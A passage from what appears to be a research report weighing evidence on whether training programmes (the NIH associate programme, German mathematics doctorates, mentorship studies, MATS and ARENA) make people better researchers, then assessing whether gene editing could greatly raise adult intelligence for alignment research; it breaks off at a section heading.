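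Weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. If interviewers recognised unrecorded talent or ambition, the people they chose might have done better than those they didn't choose even without the training.

The interviewers had little evidence to judge applicants by, because most had never published anything. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his background in literature had helped him more in the interview than his interest in hormones. His interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Azoulay and colleagues also describe a medical school in Houston that had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews. Those students did about as well as the ones it had originally chosen.

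Two statistical checks also suggest that selection does not explain the whole effect. In the first, the estimated effect on later publications was at least as large among the 1,837 applicants with no earlier publications as in the whole group. In the second, unrecorded differences between applicants would have to matter considerably more than the recorded ones to remove the effect entirely, although this result depends on assumptions about how much all the differences together could explain.

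But weighting for the recorded differences had already reduced the estimated benefits by a quarter to a half, so selection clearly mattered. The people who joined had also applied to more NIH institutes than those who did not (3.9 on average, against 2.9), which may mean they were keener on research. The true effect on publications is probably positive but smaller than 64 per cent.

People who stayed for three years later published 106 per cent more than those who did not join, and people who stayed for two years published 49 per cent more. Longer training may help more, but the most promising trainees may also have been more likely to stay.

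### Entering research or becoming better at it

The publication figures include doctors who went into private practice and published little. The programme could therefore have raised the average simply by persuading more people to become researchers.

Suppose that almost all the papers came from people who started in research jobs. Raising the share of these people from 46 to 63 per cent would increase the number of papers by 37 per cent, even if nobody became more productive. For the number to rise by 64 per cent, each researcher would also have to write about 20 per cent more papers, because 1.37 × 1.20 = 1.64.

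This is only a rough split. Azoulay and colleagues had already tried to adjust for people who left research, so the gain per researcher could be larger. It could also be smaller, because people from the programme tended to stay in research longer and so had more years to publish.

There is better evidence that the programme changed the kind of research people did. Among those who published after their training, 19.9 per cent of the papers by people who had joined were in basic science, compared with 10.7 per cent of the papers by the others. People who had joined also did more work linking laboratory findings to patients, a speciality of the NIH. Interviewers could hardly have picked out a talent for this particular kind of research, though they might have recognised general ability.

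The extra papers were no lower in quality, at least as measured by citations, since the number of highly cited papers rose by at least as large a proportion as the total. People who had joined were also more likely to publish later work cited more than anything they had written during their training.

Having some research training instead of none does not fully explain the benefit. Many people in the comparison group trained in research elsewhere, and those who joined the NIH programme spent only about six months longer in training overall. Removing the 218 people least likely to have had other research training did not reduce the estimated effect.

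However, most of the doctors were new to serious research. The programme is strong evidence that good training can turn capable newcomers into productive researchers, but much weaker evidence that similar training would improve someone who already has a doctorate and several years of experience.

### Professors expelled from Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including professors. Germany lost 18 per cent of its mathematics professors within two years. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin lost five of its 13, while many other departments lost none.

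Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to estimate how much doctoral students benefit from better professors. He studied 690 people who completed doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938, and measured a department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' work. He then compared students' outcomes before and after the dismissals, in departments that lost professors and in departments that did not. This method excludes from the estimate any permanent advantage of studying at a famous university, as well as changes that affected students everywhere.

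| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points higher |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points higher |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 percentage points higher |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 more |

These effects are very large. Each is more than half the average. Losing professors could also have harmed students by disrupting their work, whatever the quality of those professors. But some departments' measured quality rose because the professors they lost were below the department's average, so the estimate does not come only from comparing disrupted departments with undisturbed ones. It would still be too high if the best students avoided the damaged departments after 1933, which would have been easy because the average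 student changed university about once.

Becoming a professor depends partly on contacts and recommendations, so the dissertation result is stronger evidence that students did better research. Times Higher Education reports that the dismissals did the most harm to the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited, which suggests that the supervisors themselves mattered, not just the department's reputation.

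Established researchers seem to depend much less on the people around them. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) used the same dismissals to study physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs. Waldinger found that the quality of their departments did not affect their productivity, but the quality of their co-authors did. Yan and Ni similarly found that American academics who moved to more prestigious universities did no better.

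The result for co-authors may arise because someone who loses an excellent co-author also loses that person's share of the work. Working with excellent people could therefore raise a researcher's output while the collaboration lasts without making the researcher any better at working alone.

### Mentors who later won prizes

Good students seek out good mentors, so it is hard to tell how much mentors contribute to the students' success. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to solve this problem using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched scientists who would later win a prize with scientists who never won one but were similar at the time on 11 characteristics, including citations, publications, field and university rank.

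Ma and colleagues reasoned that mentors with similar reputations would attract similar students. If the future prizewinners' students later did better than the other mentors' students, the reason might be an additional skill the prizewinners had passed on, such as choosing important problems or explaining results well.

| Outcome for former students | Students of future prizewinners, relative to others | After further adjustment |
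|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Joined the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Became a "superstar" | 5.4 times | 1.5 times |

A superstar was someone who had won a prize, joined the academy and ranked in the most-cited quarter of their field. The first column covers students who graduated before their mentor won a prize. The results were similar for students who graduated at least ten years before the prize, so students probably did not choose mentors because they expected them to win.

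The groups of students looked similar in some ways when they graduated. For example, 64.5 per cent of one group and 64.8 per cent of the other got first jobs in the middle tier of universities. In an interview with Chemistry World, Roberta Sinatra, who led the study behind the Q model, praised the careful controls and said the results made sense.

But the best students may have chosen future prizewinners as mentors because they noticed qualities that did not appear in the publication record. Excellent students may also have helped their mentors win by doing some of the work that the prize rewarded. In either case, prizewinners' students would do better even if their mentors taught them nothing special.

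The adjusted figures are also an odd measure of better research. Ma and colleagues adjusted for citations to the students' own work, so the second column compares the chances of winning prizes among students with similar citation records. A difference could reflect excellent work that citations miss, or a famous mentor helping students get nominated. If good mentoring leads to more citations, the adjustment also hides some of its benefit.

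The most successful students studied topics different from their mentors' and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues conclude that independence helps. That is plausible, but the share of joint papers also falls automatically as a researcher publishes more. If two people each write five papers with a mentor, the one who leaves research after ten papers has a joint share of 50 per cent, while the one who goes on to write 100 has a share of 5 per cent.

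Later mentors may matter more than the first. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* cites an analysis of nearly 19,000 researchers in which postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than doctoral mentors did. The researchers who succeeded often combined ideas from both.

Few people have a future prizewinner as a mentor, and the average benefit of having any mentor appears to be much smaller. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which the correlation between having a mentor and academic success was 0.19. If half the students had mentors, that would be a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between those with a mentor and those without. Stronger students may find it easier to get a mentor, so the benefit of mentoring could be smaller than this.

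### Writing workshops, grant coaching and mentor training

Universities can randomly assign people to short courses more easily than to supervisors. In *Doctoral writing workshops*, Sarnecka, Silva and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 32 doctoral students in the social sciences, education and the humanities to two groups. Half took a 30-hour writing workshop over five weeks, and the other half took it after a five-week wait. In the workshop, students wrote together in silence, planned their research, and commented on short drafts of one another's work.

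The workshop clearly changed how students felt about writing and how they organised it. They enjoyed writing more and were less likely to think they needed inspiration to start. On average, the shortest block of time in which they thought they could do useful writing fell from 42 minutes to 17. In the group that had waited for the workshop, five of 15 students were making daily plans just before it, and 14 of 16 were by the end.

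It is unclear whether the workshop made students work more. During the first five weeks, software on their computers recorded an average of 77 productive hours for the workshop group and 50 for the group that was waiting. The gap was almost the same in the next five weeks, when the second group took the workshop and the first had moved on to meetings led by graduate students, so the first group may simply have worked more from the beginning. Over the ten weeks, the first group logged significantly more hours than the second, but the trial found no significant effect of the workshop itself on working time. About 39 per cent of the planned data were missing.

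Sarnecka and colleagues hoped the workshop would also improve the quality of the students' writing, but the average score fell slightly. The students had first submitted descriptions of their research, many of which they had already polished for fellowship applications. After the workshop, more of them chose to write something new, and these drafts scored about 12.5 points lower than the originals on a scale of almost 49 points. The trial was therefore a poor test of writing quality, because it compared some students' rough drafts with their finished work. With 16 people in each group, it could also reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger.

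Grant-writing courses aim to teach a skill that scientists need but rarely learn formally. The success rate for applicants seeking new R01 grants, among the NIH's most important research grants, fell from 25 per cent in 1998 to 17 per cent in 2024. *Grant writing coaching groups* describes American programmes in which experienced scientists coach small groups for several months while the participants write real applications.

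Weber-Main, Engler and colleagues (2022), in *Variations of a group coaching intervention to support early-career biomedical researchers*, describe a trial that randomly assigned groups of early-career scientists to one of four versions of group coaching. *Grant writing coaching groups* examines whether longer coaching, or more involvement from participants' own scientific mentors, affects how many grant applications they submit and how many succeed. This comparison can help organisers choose between versions, but it cannot show how much better any of them is than no coaching.

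Winning a grant is also different from becoming a better researcher, because the money can raise output by paying for staff, equipment and time. But if the NIH can fund only a fixed number of grants, one person's success means someone else misses out. Coaching would then improve research as a whole only if it led people to plan better projects or helped the agency choose better ones.

Training mentors is less direct, because the course must change what mentors do, and those changes must then improve their students' research. A trial that measured only the mentors' confidence or their students' satisfaction would not test whether the students' research improved. *Mentoring New and Early-Stage Investigators and Underrepresented Minority Faculty for Research Success*, a review of work from 2010 to 2020, calls for comparisons of mentoring at different career stages. Such comparisons would be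 especially useful for deciding whether to invest in mentors for experienced researchers.

One mentor may not be able to provide all the support a researcher needs. Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026), in *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, studied scientists with NIH career development awards, most of whom would be past their doctorates. Having mentors who advised on research was associated with publications and grants, while career help and personal support more often came from other people. These associations are based on the scientists' own reports, and may arise because successful scientists attract more mentors.

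### What the more successful training had in common

The clearest gains came from long periods of work on real research problems, with regular contact with experts.

| Training | Length | Main activity | Contact with experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH research training | Two to three years | Research projects | Supervision by NIH scientists | More research careers, papers and citations |
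| German doctorates under stronger professors | About three years on the dissertation | Original mathematics | Supervision by leading mathematicians | More dissertations in top journals, more citations |
| Writing workshop | 30 hours over five weeks | Students' own writing | A faculty member led the group | Better habits and attitudes, no measured gain in quality |
| Boot camps and bridge programmes | Two days to eight weeks | Lessons in research skills | Varied | No detectable benefit |

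Some of the advantage of longer training may come from spreading the teaching out. Feldon and colleagues describe a comparison of two statistics courses with the same content and materials, one lasting six months and the other eight weeks. Students on the longer course understood the material better during the course and immediately after it.

Longer training also lets people learn skills in a useful order. Feldon and colleagues cite research in which doctoral students improved little at designing experiments or analysing data until they could use earlier studies to develop a testable hypothesis. A boot camp that covers experimental design in the first week may teach it too early for many students. During a longer project, a supervisor can wait until the student needs a skill and then correct their attempts to use it.

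Real projects let people practise making decisions that instructors usually make in a course, such as which question to ask and when to give up on an approach. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at the NIH in the programme's early years, thought it important that trainees choose their own problems and not become "servants" in their supervisor's research. Trainees could also take evening courses in basic science, so they did not have to learn everything from their own experiments.

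The effect of feedback is harder to separate from the effects of other parts of training. The writing workshop included plenty of feedback, but much came from other students and the course lasted only five weeks. NIH trainees had frequent contact with accomplished scientists for years, but they were also surrounded by many other talented young doctors, so the results don't show how much the contact, the time and the peers each contributed. Shorter programmes, such as the alignment research fellowship MATS, can offer real projects, expert mentors and frequent feedback, but less time to learn from them.

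## What do training programmes for alignment researchers show?

Fellowships for new alignment researchers probably help some people enter the field, but nobody has shown how much they improve anyone's research. The programmes publish surveys, ratings and job figures for their participants, but don't compare those participants with similar people who did not take part. The best-documented programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021.

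### How MATS works

MATS first screens all applicants centrally. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it asked for written answers and set a 20-minute reasoning test, then tested research taste and programming in those who hoped to do experimental work. Applicants who pass apply to particular mentors, who often interview them or set a work test before ranking them. The applicants also rank the mentors' projects, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

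The research phase lasts 12 weeks, and most fellows spend it on their own project. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. A research manager also checks on most of them weekly and helps when a project stalls. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. MATS pays each fellow $19,200 for the phase and covers housing, travel and computing.

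Fellows can then apply for another six to 12 months of funded research. According to MATS (2026), about 75 per cent continue, and extensions make up around 60 per cent of the time fellows spend in the programme. A fellow who stays on could therefore do nine to 15 months of supervised research, compared with two or three years in the NIH programme.

### Ratings from the winter of 2023–24

The most detailed ratings come from a winter MATS programme almost three years ago, which admitted 63 of 429 applicants for a ten-week research phase. Fellows rated themselves on four ten-point scales at the beginning and end.

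| Skill | Average change |
|---|---|
| Depth of technical skill | +1.53 |
| Breadth of knowledge about alignment research | +1.93 |
| Research taste | +1.35 |
| Planning how their research would reduce risks from AI | +1.25 |

On the taste scale, a 5 meant that someone could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction. An 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue good directions alone. The average fellow thought they had improved by a little under half the gap between these scores in ten weeks, which would be an impressive gain if their self-assessments were accurate.

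Self-ratings are a poor measure of whether fellows improved, since some of the memory trainees also felt they had improved when their test scores had not. Fellows may also underrate their improvement, because meeting excellent researchers can show them how much they still have to learn. Many fellows would have learned something without MATS. Asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24 per cent said alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent alignment research with one, and 13 per cent taking classes.

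Mentors were also enthusiastic. They judged that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could be first author of a paper at a top conference within a year. They thought 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a research organisation. But the mentors made these judgements only once, about people they had chosen for their promise, and they might have judged them much the same on the first day.

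### What former fellows say

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. People who have left the field have less reason to answer such a survey. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of those who didn't reply were doing alignment research, to 90 per cent, if all of them were.

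Later figures suggest that the survey was roughly right. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni from nine fellowships, so it did not depend on people replying. It preliminarily estimates that about 80 per cent were still working in AI safety. MATS now gives a figure of 75 per cent for everyone who finished before 2026.

It is hard to know how many participants would be working in alignment without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent said they would have joined MATS for no pay, and people that keen might well have entered the field another way. 78 per cent said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the combined figure doesn't show how many answered only "possibly". Just 8 per cent said that MATS had made the quality of their publications "much higher". One person thought they would have improved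 more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

A second survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies, which MATS warns came mainly from engaged and successful alumni. Respondents named several ways the fellowship had helped them.

| Benefit | Times named |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
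| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Alumni named better skills more often than any other single benefit, with 32 mentions. The survey's written summary states that connections and résumés dominate the list and that alumni named skills less often. That is right only if résumés, connections and references are counted together as help with getting a job, which gives 75 mentions, though this probably counts some people more than once. Fewer than a third of respondents named better skills, even though they were probably the alumni most pleased with the programme.

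### Does MATS find good researchers or make them?

An unsigned analysis of admissions, dated May 2026, is more informative on this question. MATS almost certainly published it, because it draws on internal application records and credits some of the scoring to "Sanyu", and MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes him as the manager who runs applications. About 2,200 people applied for that summer's cohort, 600 reached the mentors, 120 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list (MATS, 2026).

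MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* checks how well information from fellows' applications predicted mentors' later ratings of them in three earlier cohorts.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variance in ratings explained | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 0% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 23% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 12% |

MATS describes these results as under 25 per cent, but two of the three are above that. All three are probably too high, because a formula fitted to so few people also fits chance patterns. Nine random numbers for each of 67 people would be expected to "explain" about 14 per cent of the variance in their ratings. The last column shows the results after the standard correction for this, assuming that MATS used all five predictors it lists for the seventh cohort and all nine for the others.

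Applications therefore predict poorly which admitted fellows will impress their mentors. They could still work well for deciding whom to admit, because the analysis leaves out everyone MATS rejected. Admitted fellows differ much less from one another than the full pool of applicants does, so there is less variation for applications to predict, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose an application score correlated at 0.6 with research performance among all 2,200 applicants, and so explained 36 per cent of the variance. If MATS simply took the 120 people with the highest scores, those scores would be only 0.37 times as spread out as in the whole pool. The correlation among the people admitted would then be:

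r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.6 × 0.37 ÷ √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.37²) ≈ 0.27

Here r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the ratio of the two spreads. A correlation of 0.27 explains about 7 per cent of the variance, so a very useful score would look almost worthless.

MATS does not choose people by a single score, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but it does appear in the data. When an applicant whom a mentor ranked was compared with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher screening score 82 per cent of the time in the whole pool, and 68 per cent of the time among those who had already passed the screening. Chance would give 50 per cent. Part of that drop is automatic, because MATS had used the score to decide who reached the mentors.

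Range restriction also casts doubt on the analysis's recommendation to give less weight to CodeSignal, a programming test. In three cohorts, test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. But applicants with poor scores may get in only if they are outstanding in some other way. The weaker programmers admitted would then tend to have other strengths, which could cancel out a real advantage from programming well. Many fellows also score too high for their scores to distinguish them. In the winter of 2023–24, 40 per cent of those admitted had full marks.

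The variation in ratings that the application does not explain cannot all be credited to training, because it includes talent that the application missed, luck with the project, and errors in the ratings. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in these scores. Good fellows may be good at everything, or mentors may give higher scores to people they like. As with practice, the share of variance explained does not measure how much anyone gained, since it would stay the same if MATS raised every fellow's rating by exactly two points.

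Publication records give some evidence that both selection and training affect what fellows publish. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that the reviewers' score for a fellow's earlier publications was the strongest predictor of whether fellows in the two latest cohorts went on to publish. So some of what fellows produce probably reflects abilities they already had.

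The same records show that people who stayed longer were more likely to have published. In four cohorts, 134 of the 179 fellows listed under what appear to be extension phases had at least one publication (75 per cent), compared with 69 of the 116 others (59 per cent). The extra training may have helped, but these fellows also had more paid time to finish a paper, and MATS offers extensions to fellows endorsed by their mentors.

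### ARENA and other programmes

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches the machine-learning skills people need for alignment experiments. It surveyed the 26 people who completed the course in summer 2026. Their average rating of their own skill rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of ten in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing language models.

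These gains are larger than those at MATS, as expected from a course that teaches specific techniques to people who are new to them. They are also easier to believe, because someone who has just built a learning algorithm has a fair idea of whether they could build another. But they are gains in technical skill, which is only one part of research.

ARENA also asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The average answer was 9.6 weeks, so by their own estimate the course saved them about a month. This saving is useful, but it happens only once and does not make later research faster. The estimate could be too low for people who would never have finished without a timetable and people to study with. One participant said the structure and motivation had helped more than the speed.

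A programme could easily take credit for jobs it did not help participants get. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs to go to when they finished the course, but all six had secured them before it began. In 2026, an evaluation specialist checked 17 programmes, including MATS and ARENA, and found that none had published results for a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected.

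There is even less evidence about researchers who already work in the field. Over several years, one coach asked between 12 and 20 people at alignment organisations how they tried to get better at research. More than half had no answer, thought the work was too messy to improve at directly, or said the best way to improve was to do research. When the coach later discussed the question with researchers in more depth, most came up with plenty of ideas, such as getting better at choosing the next task or breaking a problem into parts.

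These were informal chats, and the coach offers sessions of this kind, so they are only weak evidence that researchers neglect their own training. Learning by doing research is also a reasonable plan, judging by the NIH programme. But the NIH trainees, unlike someone working alone, had experienced scientists to correct them.

### The missing trial

MATS turns away so many people that it could run a randomised trial without leaving any places empty. Mentors would first pick the applicants they most wanted. For each remaining place, a mentor would name two people they would be equally happy to supervise, and a lottery would choose between them. If 63 of the 120 places were filled this way, one cohort would provide 63 fellows and 63 similar people who had missed out. The waiting list in the summer of 2026 had about 63 people on it.

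For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, the trial would need roughly this many people:

people in each group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect size)²

The formula assumes that the trial measures research ability perfectly. If only 60 per cent of the variance in scores reflected real differences in quality, and the rest came from chance and disagreement between raters, the trial would need to be considerably larger.

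| True gain (standard deviations) | People per group, perfect scores | Cohorts | People per group, noisy scores | Cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 1 | 105 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 3 | 291 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 7 | 655 | 11 |

MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. If each has about 120 places, MATS could recruit enough people in under two years to detect a gain of 0.3, even with noisy scores.

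Both groups could do the same kind of paid research task before the programme, six months after it and two years after it. Each time, they might have two weeks to investigate an unfamiliar question, with the same computing budget and AI tools. At least two experts would then score each report without knowing who wrote it or which group they were in. Mentors' ratings would not work as the outcome, because only one group would have mentors. Papers written during the fellowship would not be a fair test, since fellows get their mentor's ideas and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

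The task would measure whether fellows had become better at research, but not whether they went on to do more of it. So after two years the experts should also judge the best research each person had done since the programme ended, again without seeing names. Anyone who had left research would count as having produced none. MATS should publish its analysis plan before the lottery and analyse everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to, including people who drop out.

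Some of the people who missed out would find similar training elsewhere or get into MATS the next time they applied. If 30 per cent did so and gained as much as the trained group, a true effect of 0.5 would look like 0.35, and the trial would need about 130 people in each group. Paying people to complete the later tasks would help keep them in the study.

Supporters of the fellowships have objected to a trial that allocates some places by lottery. They say that mentors are volunteers who want the best people, and that the field can't risk weakening a cohort or wait years for results. A lottery between people whom the mentor rates equally should weaken a cohort very little, and the programme would run as normal until the results were available. A more serious limitation is that the trial would cover only borderline applicants. If most of the benefit comes from what MATS does for a few exceptional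 people, the trial would miss it. But exceptional people are the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, and a funder deciding whether to pay for more places needs to know the effect on borderline applicants.

MATS could start sooner by using its existing records to compare past applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. This would be weaker evidence than a lottery, because the mentors may have had good reasons for their choices. But it wouldn't need a new cohort, and most of these people's jobs and papers are public.

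## Could biological enhancement make adults much more intelligent within ten years?

Biological treatments are very unlikely to make working researchers much more intelligent by the end of 2036. Editing genes throughout the brain could in principle help people who are already adults, and so could implanting electrodes that exchange signals with it. There is a detailed proposal for gene editing, but it depends on several steps that nobody has achieved. Implants have helped paralysed patients, but nobody knows how one could improve a healthy person's reasoning.

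### Why some people want such large gains

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless companies stop trying to build it. They think alignment is solvable but far beyond today's researchers. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare these researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a convincing theory from a correct one. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when an experiment fails, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice their errors in time.

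In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen sets the goal of creating many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally. Someone with an IQ of 145 would have to gain four standard deviations to reach it, whereas modafinil's average effect on test scores is about 0.12 standard deviations.

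The argument for such a high target is that alignment is short of good ideas. TsviBT, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), points out that anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but a surgeon needs to know exactly where to cut. Similarly, it may take many more ideas to build a safe AI than a dangerous one.

### Would smarter people make AI more dangerous?

Smarter people might also speed up the AI development that Yudkowsky and TsviBT fear. TsviBT collects the arguments for this view in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), without endorsing all of them. People who make AI more powerful can test their ideas on existing systems, divide the work among large teams and earn a lot of money. Alignment researchers may have to solve problems that will appear only in future systems, and each step may depend on the one before. Extra intelligence could therefore speed up AI development more than alignment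 research.

Enhancement might not help even if it sped up alignment research and work on superintelligence equally. Suppose that, at current rates, solving alignment would take 30 years and building a dangerous superintelligence would take 15. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, alignment would take 15 years and the dangerous system seven and a half. The dangerous system would still arrive first, and governments would have half as long to prevent it. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to speed it up more than twice as much as it sped up work on superintelligence.

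TsviBT replies that hardly anyone thinks the world would be safer if people were less intelligent, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest. Smarter AI developers might also understand the danger and stop, and the public would find it harder to ignore warnings from many brilliant people. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that smarter people might design better treaties even if they couldn't solve alignment.

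This reply relies heavily on the claim that intelligence makes people more cautious. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objects that millions of exceptionally intelligent people already exist, and almost none work on the risks from AI. Enhancing only alignment researchers would avoid much of the problem, but TsviBT thinks restricting access this way would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught.

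Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies. They want the companies to shut down first, which would give those researchers years or decades to work. They say enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032.

### Embryo methods are too slow

TsviBT's preferred method is to change the genes people are born with. Parents using IVF can already choose among their embryos with the help of a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that become eggs and sperm, and the child could pass the changes on.

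Neither method can produce a working researcher within ten years. A child conceived in December 2026 would be nine in December 2036 and might finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. Large gains in intelligence would take longer, because the techniques for producing them don't exist yet. One estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that $200 million to $1 billion could make such gains technically possible in five to ten years, but the children would then have to grow up.

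Companies have also struggled to make progress. Undark (2026) names three startups that had considered editing embryos for pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics have since closed, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The report mentions money problems and internal conflict.

### A plan to edit the adult brain

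The founders of Bootstrap Bio, Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, originally wanted to treat adults. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), written under the names GeneSmith and kman, they proposed changing hundreds or thousands of genetic variants in cells throughout the brain. They hoped to make alignment researchers smarter before AI became as capable as humans.

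The original CRISPR tool cuts both strands of DNA, which can damage or destroy a chromosome. The plan relies on two gentler tools. A base editor chemically changes one DNA letter into another, and a prime editor cuts one strand and writes in a short new sequence.

Denecke and Korpan assume that about 20,000 common variants affect intelligence, each by an average of 0.2 IQ points. They then reduce the expected benefit for five reasons.

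| Assumption | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|
| Half of the intended edits succeed in an average brain cell | 50% |
| A variant has half as much effect when edited in an adult as in an embryo | 50% |
| Editors can reach most of the variants | 90% |
| A few variants are in protein-coding DNA, where mistakes are more dangerous | 98% |
| Unwanted changes do a little harm | 95% |

Multiplying these shares leaves 21 per cent of the benefit. A rough version of their calculation for 2,500 edits is:

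gain ≈ number of edits × average effect × share kept

2,500 × 0.2 × 0.21 ≈ 105 IQ points

This is close to the gain of over 100 points that Denecke and Korpan think is possible with much better genetic data. Their computer model is more complicated because it chooses the most useful variants first and allows for mistakes in identifying them. But the simple version shows how much the result depends on each assumption. If only 5 per cent of the edits succeeded in an average cell, the gain would fall to about 10 points.

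### Finding the right variants

With the data available in 2023, Denecke and Korpan expected far less. They estimated that perfect edits in an embryo would add at most about 30 points, so the same edits in an adult would add about six. Their genetic predictor used data from about 135,000 people. They wanted intelligence scores from about three million people, which a large DNA-testing company could perhaps collect from its customers.

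Polygenic scores have become useful for predicting intelligence. TsviBT cites one that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. But a variant can help predict intelligence without affecting it. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant with no effect may be associated with higher IQ only because it sits next to one that does affect it, and editing the first variant would not change intelligence. Sequencing whole genomes makes it easier to identify the variant responsible, though separating close neighbours remains difficult.

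Parents also provide their children's home as well as their genes, so some variants may be linked to test scores partly through upbringing. Studies that compare siblings remove much of this influence and tend to find weaker genetic effects, especially on education. There is much more data on education than on intelligence, but it is a less reliable guide to which variants to edit.

The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants add up. This assumption works fairly well for differences between living people, but taken literally, it implies that an ideal set of common variants would produce an IQ of about 900, which Denecke and Korpan don't believe. Their 100-point gain would also take a researcher's IQ from 130 to 230, far beyond that of anyone in the genetic data.

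### Making thousands of edits

Denecke and Korpan found one experiment in which scientists made 31 different edits in the same cell with base editors, and three with prime editors. These were laboratory-grown cells that are unusually easy to edit. By the simple formula, 31 average edits in an adult brain would add 1.3 IQ points. If scientists knew exactly which variants had the largest effects, choosing those might raise the gain to about five points.

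The plan's 2,500 edits would therefore take 81 rounds of treatment at 31 edits per round. Even at the 100 edits per round that Denecke and Korpan suggest, they would take 25 rounds.

Each round would also introduce errors. The cleanest prime editor in their comparison makes about 80 correct edits for each unwanted insertion or deletion at the target. If half of the 2,500 edits succeeded, each cell would have about 16 of these errors, plus any changes elsewhere in its DNA. Denecke and Korpan note that an average neuron already has about 1,500 random mutations by age 45 and usually still works. This is somewhat reassuring, but they acknowledge that editing errors are more likely than random mutations to occur in parts of the genome that do something important.

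### Reaching the brain's cells

Delivery may be the hardest step. Denecke and Korpan's first choice is lipid nanoparticles, tiny bubbles of fat like those in some Covid vaccines. The nanoparticles would carry instructions for making the editor and a guide that directs it to the right place in the DNA. Doctors would inject them into a vein, since blood vessels reach every part of the brain.

Most injected nanoparticles end up in the liver, and the blood-brain barrier keeps others out of the brain. Denecke and Korpan cite an experiment that got nanoparticles across this barrier by attaching a molecule that the cells lining the brain's blood vessels let through. But those particles carried chemotherapy drugs to the brain's support cells, which is a different task from carrying gene editors into billions of neurons. Viruses enter cells more easily, but the first dose primes the immune system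 to attack later ones, which makes 25 or more rounds very difficult.

Gene editing inside the body works for some simpler problems. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* describes an early trial, reported in November 2025, in which a treatment cut harmful cholesterol by about half within two weeks, and the reduction lasted at least 60 days. But cholesterol treatments act on the liver, where nanoparticles naturally collect, and they don't need to change thousands of genes.

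The brain remains much harder to reach. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), TsviBT was still asking for ways to speed up research on delivery to the brain.

### Would the edits still matter in an adult?

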